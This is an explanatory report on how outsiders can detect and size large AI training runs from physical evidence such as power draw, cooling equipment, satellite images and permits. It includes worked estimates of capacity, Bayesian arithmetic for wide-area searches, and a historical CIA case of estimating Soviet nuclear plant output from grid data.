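# Physical signatures of large AI training runs and how far outsiders can detect them

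## What a large training run consists of physically

A training run is the computation, lasting days to months, that sets or changes the parameters of an AI model, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs use a hundred thousand or more specialized chips at once. That many chips need buildings, as much electricity as a city, and outdoor machinery to remove their heat. Before the site can operate, someone must apply for permits, order transformers and sign power contracts. Outsiders can photograph or measure some of this and find a good deal more in public files. A physical signature is an effect of the equipment or the computation that an instrument can measure. A record is a document or data entry that the project leaves behind, such as an air permit. How much signatures and records reveal depends on what is on the site and what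 the chips there are doing.

### Many chips, one computation

Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many simple calculations in parallel) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. At the start of a run, the developer spreads copies or pieces of the model across the chips and gives them different portions of the training data. For a language model, the data is text split into fragments called tokens. The chips compute predictions of the next token, compare them with the actual token, and calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. They then exchange these corrections over the network and combine them, so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and repeat the process with the next portion of data.

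According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, the chips compute, pause to communicate, and compute again in near lockstep. Their power draw rises and falls with this cycle, which lasts from about a second to tens of seconds in the measurements cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026).

All the chips exchange data in every cycle, so the links between them have to be fast, which is a strong reason to put the chips close together. The exchange also means that one failed chip can hold up thousands. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a run on 504 GPUs, treats interruptions and restarts as a normal part of the work, so a run that lasts two months will include periods when training stops. It mentions another run, of a 102-billion-parameter model, in which a data-loading fault stretched the start-up to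 more than eight hours.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference

Pre-training builds a model from scratch in a long run over a huge body of data. Post-training then adapts the model. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers.

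A training run can include a large amount of inference. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, and generating an attempt is physically the same computation as inference. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers can generate attempts and update the model on separate chips, so that the two steps overlap. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training the model took 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning took about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for every chip that updated the model. So during reinforcement learning, the larger of the two stages, around four-fifths of the chips were doing inference.

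*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows estimates in which final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing at each of three developers (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models. The overview also estimates that training a recent leading model took around 10^26 arithmetic operations and that a chatbot response takes around 10^14, so one such training run uses as much computation as roughly a trillion responses.

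*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that training and inference often run in physically separate facilities. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one facility can run many workloads in parallel or divide its chips among several users. Reinforcement learning also combines training and inference by design. A building full of AI chips is therefore evidence of the capacity to train models, but only weak evidence that training is happening there.

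### From the power line to the outside air

Electricity reaches the site over high-voltage lines or comes from gas turbines on the site. On-site generation is called behind-the-meter because the power never passes through the utility's meter. Some sites use both. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, was to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

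A substation and further transformers lower the voltage in steps, and switchgear distributes the current. If the main supply fails, uninterruptible power supplies, which are essentially large batteries, provide power for the seconds it takes the backup generators to start. The current then goes to the racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall, and through the servers' power supplies to the chips. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a typical data center rack.

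All of that power has to leave again. A chip lifts no weight and drives no shaft, and the only product of its work that leaves the building is information, carried by a negligible amount of light in optical fibers. The rest of the electricity becomes heat, including what the pumps and fans use. The energy balance of a data center is then very simple:

electric power in = heat flowing out + heat building up inside

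The last term cannot stay large for long. If 100 MW of heat flowed into a cooling loop holding 1,000 tonnes of water and none of the heat escaped, the water would warm by about 1.4 °C every minute. Averaged over an hour or more, a site that draws 100 MW therefore gives off very nearly 100 MW of heat. An operator can choose where and in what form to release the heat, but must release it. Turbines on the site add to the total, because a simple gas turbine converts less than half of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as hot exhaust.

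Inside the building, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, then passes its heat to a stream of water, which carries it outdoors. The equipment that handles the power and the heat is too big to keep under the roof, and it is most of what an outsider can see:

- A substation is a yard of transformers and switches where the high-voltage lines end, although in China a plain rectangular building often covers it.
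- Backup generators are box-shaped units, usually diesel, that stand in a row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A cooling tower exposes warm water to the outside air and evaporates part of it, which cools the rest.
- An air-cooled chiller is a refrigerating machine with fans on top that draw outside air over its hot coils, so it evaporates no water.
- A dry cooler has the fans and coils but no refrigeration, and works only while the outside air is cooler than the liquid in the coils.

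### Units for power and computing

Published power figures for the same site can differ by half without either being wrong, because they describe different quantities. IT power is the electricity used by servers and network equipment. Facility power is all the electricity the site uses, including cooling and electrical losses. Either figure can refer to capacity, which is the most that could be drawn, or to the actual draw at a given time.

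The usual link between the two is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's energy use divided by that of its IT equipment over the same period. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and up. Both figures appear in the methodology of Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates for individual AI data centers. For capacities, it uses a variant called peak PUE, the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than the yearly average because the cooling must be able to handle the hottest days. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

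Because chip models differ so much, computing capacity needs its own unit. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic of the Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, but its figure includes a shortcut for data full of zeros that is rarely used in training. A cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents is its number of chips times their peak 8-bit speed, divided by the H100's. The unit ignores memory and networking, which also affect real performance.

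### A cluster of 100,000 chips, worked through

Take 100,000 H100s in servers of eight, each server with a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches. With a peak PUE of 1.2:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100,000 ÷ 8 | 12,500 |
| Server power | 12,500 × 10.2 kW | 127.5 MW |
| IT power | 127.5 MW × 1.14 | about 145 MW |
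| Facility power | 145 MW × 1.2 | about 174 MW |

The chips account for only 70 MW of this, at 700 W each. As a shortcut, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling, power distribution and the rest. That gives 175 MW, which is nearly the same total.

These are capacities, and real servers may never reach them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an eight-H100 server rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW during training. At that level, the cluster's IT power would peak near 120 MW. A peak PUE of 1.4, however, would raise the facility's capacity to 203 MW. Even someone who knew the exact number and model of the chips would therefore be uncertain about the facility's power by some tens of megawatts.

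Over a 90-day training run, or 2,160 hours, the cluster would use 377 GWh at full facility power. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers average 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would reduce the total to 226 to 301 GWh. A run that keeps its chips busy would probably fall toward the top of that range.

At peak speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second have a combined speed of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could perform at most 1.5 × 10^27 operations. No run gets near this maximum, because chips spend time exchanging results, fetching data and recovering from faults. If utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves, is one third, the run performs about 5 × 10^26 operations.

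The result is realistic. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26 operations and about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. These figures don't confirm the assumed utilization, because a shorter run at higher utilization fits them just as well. At 40% utilization, the same work takes 73 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take under 18 days on this cluster at one-third utilization.

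A much smaller installation can also produce a capable model. Reflection AI pre-trained its 501-billion-parameter model on 6,144 chips, using 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, so the run took up 96 racks. At a little over 100 kW per rack, they would draw more than 10 MW, around a tenth of the load in the example.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The largest AI data centers are now far bigger than a 100,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware and share a chip owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, "nearby" means less than 10 km apart. The table below lists the five largest in Epoch AI's data at the end of November 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

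| Site | Owner | IT power capacity (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in computing capacity because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. The 100,000 H100s in the example would work out to about 690 H100s per megawatt. Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power therefore requires knowing or guessing which chips it uses. The ranking is also unstable. In early November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. It expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value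 about 80% of the time. The 99 sites in the database had a combined capacity of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

Since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only six record-setting events, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year; when Epoch AI varied the underlying estimates at random, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Power growth may soon slow, because the three record sites projected for 2028 have about half the power capacity that the trend predicts.

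The size of a site does not establish the size of the training runs it hosts. At one-third utilization, all of Colossus 2 could finish the 90-day example in about six days, but a site that large may never operate as a single cluster, even with all its servers on one network. A run can also span several sites, though Epoch AI describes training across linked campuses as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below the scale of the leading models.

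## What it means to detect a training run from outside

Someone who reports having detected a large training run may have answered any of six different questions:

1. Existence: is there an AI data center at all?
2. Location: where is it?
3. Capacity: how much power could it draw, and how much could it compute?
4. Operation: is it running now?
5. Attribution: who owns the chips, and who uses them?
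6. Activity: are the chips training a model?

Outsiders can have evidence that a data center exists without knowing where it is. Customs data could show that 50,000 AI chips entered a country, which is good evidence that a data center exists there, without showing which building holds them.

Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI tend to use fewer categories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates the goal of finding chips from the goal of checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run. The six-way division is more useful for judging evidence, because a satellite image or a permit can often help answer only one or two of the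 six questions.

Outsiders can be more confident about some facts about a site than about others. Epoch AI's entry for a Google site in Omaha, for example, gives the location, an IT power of 237 MW, a computing capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents and the status "operational". It names Google as the owner of the chips, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". These details don't show whether the site is being used for training, since such a site can also run inference.

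Just attributing a training run can involve three parties. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) classify about 40% of data centers as "colocation", where one company runs the building, power and cooling for hardware that belongs to others. The hardware's owner can then rent it over the internet to a third party.

Suppose an observer has answered the first five questions about a hypothetical site. It stands beside a river in a known county and holds 100,000 H100s. Its capacity is 174 MW, and it has drawn about 130 MW all month. A cloud company owns the chips and rents all of them to one AI developer. That developer could be pre-training a model on the whole cluster, answering customers' questions, running several hundred small experiments, or doing reinforcement learning with most of the chips on inference. The buildings, the permits and the month's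 electricity bill could look the same in every case. Conversely, the release of a new model shows that a training run took place, but the developer may never disclose where.

### Three positions for the observer

What an observer can learn depends on who cooperates. Without cooperation, the observer can use satellite images, public files, news reports and any trade data for sale. If a utility or local authority cooperates, the observer may also see meter readings and unpublished applications, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. Installing an instrument at the site, such as a power meter on a row of racks or a camera in the data hall, normally requires the operator's consent or a legal order.

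Wasil and colleagues similarly sort their ten methods, but by whose agreement each one requires. "National technical means" need little or no help from the country under suspicion, "access-dependent" methods need its approval, and "hardware-dependent" methods need rules about the chips themselves. Electricity data counts as a national technical means because a state could steal it from the grid operator or install its own measuring devices, whereas an ordinary researcher would have to ask the utility.

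Inspectors who reach the site may still be unable to answer the sixth question. Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state trying to deceive inspectors could make it hard to classify the chips' work from measures such as power consumption. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then record what known workloads look like on the same chips. They are more hopeful about limiting what the chips can do. If inspectors restricted the data flowing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, the group could still answer text queries but could not efficiently take part in a large training run.

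The observer's position also affects the mix of signatures and records. A signature exists whether or not anyone reports it, but someone has to measure it at the right time, and clouds can spoil a photograph. A record can appear before construction starts and can contain facts that no camera could capture, such as a tenant's name or the power planned for 2028. But people write records for their own purposes, so a press release may describe the project as its author hopes it will be.

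Known-site monitoring is very different from wide-area search. In known-site monitoring, an analyst watches a place already suspected or declared to be a data center and has to interpret only a few buildings. Wide-area search means looking for unknown data centers across a region or country, where every large building is a candidate and nearly all of them are used for something else.

### Why a good classifier can produce mostly false leads

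Three rates determine how useful a search is. The detection rate is the share of targets that a test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all tested cases that are targets.

The base rate for large data centers is low. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, out of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of all sizes (both are 70% confidence intervals). They thought only a small fraction of the large ones held a supercomputer. A satellite search also has to distinguish data centers from warehouses, factories and cold stores, which are far more numerous.

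Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 40 are AI data centers. A program examines satellite images of all of them and flags 95% of the AI data centers and 2% of the other buildings. An observer then checks every flagged building against a utility's list of very large power connections, which includes 90% of the AI data centers and 1% of the other buildings. All of these numbers are invented.

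| | Buildings | Flagged in images | Flagged and on the utility's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| Other buildings | 99,960 | 1,999 | 20 |
| Share that are AI data centers | 0.04% | 1.9% | 63% |

The program misses only two of its targets, yet about 98% of its leads are false. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

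Before the search, the odds that a given building is an AI data center are about 1 to 2,500. A flag from the images multiplies those odds by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5, raising them to about 1 to 53. Appearing on the utility's list as well multiplies them by a further 90, to 1.7 to 1. The images alone flag 2,037 buildings, which is too many for an inspection team to visit, but a team might manage the 54 that are also on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining evidence in this way, using satellite images and open-source information to guide inspections of suspect sites.

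An observer who requires flags from both sources misses six of the 40 data centers instead of two. The extra misses hardly matter to a researcher estimating a country's total capacity, but they matter a lot to an inspector worried about a single secret site, especially since an operator who hides a site on purpose will lower the detection rate further.

The calculation also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an innocent building wrongly flagged by one is no more likely than other innocent buildings to be wrongly flagged by the other. This may well be false, because the buildings that look like data centers from above probably include factories with a lot of cooling equipment, which also need large power connections. If the utility's list included 30% of the false leads instead of 1%, about 600 of them would remain, and only around 5% of the surviving leads would be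 right. Two news articles based on the same permit are an even clearer example of dependence, since they amount to one source.

Monitoring known sites avoids most of this problem. If the same program checks a shortlist of 80 buildings, half of them AI data centers, about 98% of the buildings it flags will be AI data centers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the same effect for detectors of AI-written essays. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 16% of flagged essays are AI-written if 1% of all the essays are, and 95% if half of them are.

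This arithmetic cannot show that an AI data center is being used for a training run. If a site is equally likely to appear in the images and on the utility's list whether it is training or serving customers, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds of training do not change. More sources of the same kind would not change them either.

### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to determine from them the number of chips, their type and how much power they consume. This summary of their view comes from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists report that defends the method. The report accepts that satellites cannot see chips under a roof, but argues that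 images can independently verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

The two sides mostly address different questions. Heim and Pilz's doubts about the number and type of chips concern capacity, while their doubt about power consumption concerns both capacity and operation. The strongest evidence in the Federation of American Scientists' report concerns whether buildings exist at an already known location and how far along they are.

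Its case study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, is persuasive on that point. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the images were also incompatible with the company's October 2024 promise that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 Khazna was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

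The sides do address the same question about capacity, and each is partly right. For xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, estimates based on counting the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The images therefore gave the right order of magnitude, but the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Computing capacity is even more uncertain. If the chips are unknown, the differences in computing per megawatt among the five largest sites widen the spread to nearly fourfold. Records of which chips the site holds would narrow it, much as Heim and Pilz's argument implies. Images taken during construction may help a little, because the layout of an unfinished floor can show how many rows of racks it will hold.

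The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges more limits on detecting whether a site is operating and on finding sites in the first place. Once a site is complete, ordinary images show little change apart from vehicles, which indicate only that staff are probably there. The report also describes such images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings can be too generic to recognize, even though it deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

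*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an AI agreement, states much more confidently that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and may fail below that. Both views can be correct if "detect" means recognizing a data center when the camera is already pointed at it. A claim of reliable detection in a wide-area search is incomplete without a false-alarm rate.

Epoch AI estimated in early December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. This figure doesn't show how much capacity outsiders could detect, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. A determined search might find many of the missing sites or few of them.

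Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centers. They note that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and that spreading training over many sites would make any single building less informative.

### Soviet nuclear plants and a censored photograph

In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much nuclear material the Soviet Union was producing at closed sites in the Urals. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt's article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves set out to estimate production from the sites' power supply, since the output of such a plant is proportional to the electricity it consumes.

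In August 1958 Reeves, who had once worked in electric power control in Boston, found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. It showed a wall-sized diagram of the network behind the operators. Censors had taped over the names and meters but left the pattern of lines visible. Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station because he had seen its line connections in a Soviet trade journal, and he worked outward from there. He took certain dots to be generators, and at two stations the number of dots matched what a British delegation had reported after a visit.

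Reeves also used a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals, which listed a high-voltage line from Nizhnyaya Tura to the city of Sverdlovsk as 102 miles long. He measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets enriched uranium. By his own count, which Lowenhaupt suspected was low, Reeves used 103 references from newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 delegation reports and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from reconnaissance balloons confirmed the routes of several lines.

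In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and a detailed study of the pictures indicated that his figure was about 10% too high. The agreement is impressive, although both estimates were made remotely. The flight couldn't check his estimate for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, 150 MW give or take 30%, because of cloud cover.

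Reeves was monitoring known sites without Soviet cooperation. The CIA already knew or suspected where the plants were, and he studied their capacity and operation. He could estimate uranium output at Verkh Neyvinsk from its power consumption because the agency already knew what the plant made. The agency didn't know what the complex at Nizhnyaya Tura did, and although Reeves worked out that it consumed up to 100 MW, he couldn't tell from that figure what the power was for. The site turned out to be making and storing nuclear weapons.

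## Finding data centers and estimating their capacity from overhead images

Most of the equipment that powers and cools an AI data center is outdoors, so an analyst can count it in a sharp enough overhead photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a public procedure for estimating power and computing capacity from these counts.

### Recognizing a data center

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m per pixel. A data hall 300 m long spans 30 of those pixels, so cleared land and new buildings are easy to see, but a cooling fan 5.5 m across is smaller than one pixel. At 50 cm the same fan is 11 pixels wide, and the Federation of American Scientists considers that resolution good enough to identify substations, backup generators and cooling towers. Air-cooled chillers are harder to identify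 because their fans are only about a meter across. To count those, Epoch AI looks for images at 30 cm or finer.

Sharp commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over a country of 500,000 square kilometers would cost at least $7.5 million. It therefore makes sense to begin with free images and buy sharp ones only for promising places.

From above, data halls look like many warehouses: both are large, flat-roofed buildings, often white or pale. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A warehouse is more likely to have trucks and loading bays along its edges. The generators have no fans on top, which helps distinguish them from chillers. Gas turbines, if the site has them, are larger and have round exhaust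 stacks.

Any one of the three features can be misleading on its own. A substation beside the hall may serve a neighboring factory, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, so only their cooling towers are visible.

Even all three together show only that a building uses a lot of electricity and that its operator wants to keep it running through a power cut. The same is true of an ordinary cloud data center, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to separate AI data centers from other kinds. An unusual amount of cooling for the floor area hints at AI chips, because racks of them use much more power than ordinary racks, but an older AI cluster and a dense conventional one could look the same.

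### Dating the construction

A series of images can also show when a site was built. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages: clearing the site, laying out the data halls, building the foundations, erecting the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. The free 10 m images are often enough to date the clearing and the roof. Commissioning, when engineers test the finished systems, happens largely indoors, so analysts have to infer when a building became operational.

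Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for Google's Nebraska site, shows how imprecise that inference can be. Land clearing began in November 2021. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating in April 2024, because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. It dates the second to November 2024, when the cooling towers looked newly finished, but was not confident that the building was operational until April 2025. It dates the third to the end of June 2026, because an image from May showed a little work remaining. Each date could easily be wrong by a few months. Checking whether the equipment is running requires other evidence, such as heat or moving fans.

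### From fans to megawatts

Outdoor cooling equipment is useful for estimating capacity because it has to remove nearly all the heat that the chips produce. Epoch AI's cooling model has six steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, such as cooling towers or air-cooled chillers.
2. Count the units and the fans on each unit.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the ground area of the units.
4. Estimate the capacity of one unit from these features, using a regression (a formula fitted to data) for that type of equipment. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
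5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get the IT power.
6. Multiply the IT power by the peak PUE to get the facility power.

The fifth step is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Its capacity therefore lies between the IT power and the facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. The model uses these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

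A permit for the site allows a check. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's answer is within 1% of this. The permit states the water flow, but the heat removed also depends on how much the towers cool the water. The rule of thumb assumes they cool it by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If they cooled it by 7 °C, the same flow would carry away about 267 MW.

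Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so the cooling overhead should lie between 1 and 1.2. At 1.1, the building's IT power would be 191 MW and its facility power about 230 MW. But Epoch AI's entry for the site lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, with no explanation for the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them well below their nominal capacity, and a photograph would look the same in both cases. The close match with the permit is therefore good evidence that the model can estimate the size of cooling towers, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate the power of the servers they cool.

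### From megawatts to chips

If Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it calculates the IT power from them and trusts the result more than the cooling model's. Usually it has to work in the opposite direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead is the 14% allowance for IT equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two into a factor of 1.74. A building with 79 MW of IT power could then run about 45,000 chips that use 1 kW each.

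Analysts normally guess the type of chip from the data center's owner and opening date. Epoch AI estimates which chips each company has bought over time and assumes that they enter service one quarter after the sale. It assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mixture of two generations of TPUs.

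The effects of this guess are clear at Omaha, where Epoch AI assigns every building the same IT power. The figures below come from changes in Epoch's running totals for the site.

| Building | Estimated opening | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
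| 4 (projected) | January 2028 | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 (projected) | July 2028 | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

By these estimates, the third building has 2.3 times the computing capacity of the second for the same power. An analyst who assumed that Google had filled the third building with the older chips would underestimate its capacity by that factor, even with a perfect power estimate. An analyst could also misjudge an old building if the owner replaced its chips without changing anything outside.

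Errors in power and in computing per megawatt multiply. If the power estimate is 1.4 times too high and the assumed computing per megawatt is 1.6 times too high, the computing estimate is 2.24 times too high. The two errors will often partly cancel, though. Suppose that each factor covers 80% of cases, that the errors are independent, and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The factor that covers 80% of cases for the combined estimate is then:

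exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.6)²)) ≈ 1.8

A computing estimate of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then mean a range of roughly 56,000 to 180,000. Knowing the power exactly would reduce the error factor only from 1.8 to 1.6, because the other error is larger.

### Accuracy and known failures

Epoch AI describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to adjust the model after initially finding larger errors.

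Epoch AI's broader judgment, that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, is a safer guide. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Larger errors are possible because a still image can't show how the operator runs the equipment, such as how fast the fans spin, so the model has to assume typical operating conditions. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the equipment's real capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts, though Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

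Misidentifying the cooling equipment in the first step can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each twenty feet (6.1 m) across, which is wider than the fans on Omaha's cooling towers. They blow air over fins that carry liquid in a sealed loop, and Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* states that this loop will cool more than 90% of the facility. Because the loop doesn't evaporate water, each fan removes far less heat than a fan of the same size on a cooling tower.

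Epoch AI now lists Fairwater at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the false reading, and cites company disclosures and regulatory filings alongside the images. This is probably the capacity of the first building alone, since Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* describes the shell of the second as almost complete in May 2026. Expectations for the site have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings by late 2027, or around a gigawatt for a single building, but warned that these figures were more speculative than its others.

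Epoch AI caught the 1.5 GW error because the number was absurd. If the same confusion had turned 100 MW into 250 MW at a less famous site, the result might have looked reasonable.

Some data centers, such as Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling fans outside for the model to count. Amazon's design can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model, although it expects the design to become less practical as the power density of chips rises. Someone who has seen other buildings like these can still recognize them, so images can show that Amazon has a site but not its capacity.

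Another way to estimate capacity is from floor area. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) used machine learning to fill in missing power capacities, mainly from each building's floor area and whether it was a hyperscale facility, a very large site typical of big cloud companies. The model explained 77% of the variation in capacity. That is reasonably good for data centers in general, but a model trained on older buildings will probably underestimate the capacity of halls full of AI chips.

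A substation can help outsiders estimate a data center's capacity if they know the capacity of a similar substation. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had labeled a planned substation as 150 MW on a satellite image. When a third substation of about the same size appeared, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could supply about 150 MW too. That estimate matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. But the inference depended on the utility's label, and a substation can have more capacity than the data center uses.

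### Searching without an address

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. It has also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers it came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. In Mississippi the analysts already knew the county, the owner and what the owner's buildings look like, advantages they would not have in a true wide-area search.

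In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for detecting data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* bases its 10 MW visibility threshold on these results.

These results are encouraging for large sites, but they don't locate the threshold precisely. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence, because even a program that recognized 53% of such small sites would miss all four about one time in twenty. According to the survey, its threshold rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The survey gives no false-alarm rate for the program.

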